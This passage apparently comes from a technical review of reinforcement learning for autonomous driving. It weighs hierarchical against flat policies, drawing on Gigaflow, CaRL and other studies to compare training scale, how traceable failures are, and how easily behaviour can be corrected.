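Gigaflow shows that a flat policy will discover long manoeuvres by trial and error with enough simulated driving. This weakens a common argument for hierarchy, which is that flat policies seldom make such discoveries. The flat agent that never escaped from slow traffic in Zhang and colleagues' study had far less practice. CaRL and Gigaflow show that good driving in simulation doesn't require a hierarchy, but neither paper compares its policy with a hierarchy trained on the same amount of data, so a hierarchy might have learned the same things from less experience.

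Few projects can train on that scale. Gigaflow is fast because it reduces traffic to positions, sizes and speeds, with no camera images. In CARLA, which is much slower, ten million steps took Jaeger and colleagues 22 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, Gigaflow's trillion steps would take about 250 years. A hierarchy could matter more when experience is this slow to collect, though it didn't reduce the amount needed in De Cooman and Suykens's highway study.

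Levels can also make failures easier to trace. Sisask and colleagues had to watch more than 200 recordings to find out why their car broke the rules. With a hierarchy like the one at the stop line, they could at least have seen in a log whether the car had chosen to stop. Failures in a flat policy can be partly traced if it keeps its objectives separate, as Abouelazm and colleagues' network does, because an engineer can then see which objective ruled out an action.

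Reuse is not clearly an advantage of hierarchy alone, because Gigaflow's single network can drive a truck or a bicycle, cautiously or aggressively, when the designer changes its inputs. Correcting one behaviour in a single network is harder. To make the Tartu car stop at stop signs, Sisask and colleagues would have to label the signs, add a penalty, retrain the whole network, which took eight to ten days to train, and check that nothing else had changed. If stopping were a separate option, an engineer could change when it must start without changing the lane-change policy, although the upper level might still need some retraining.
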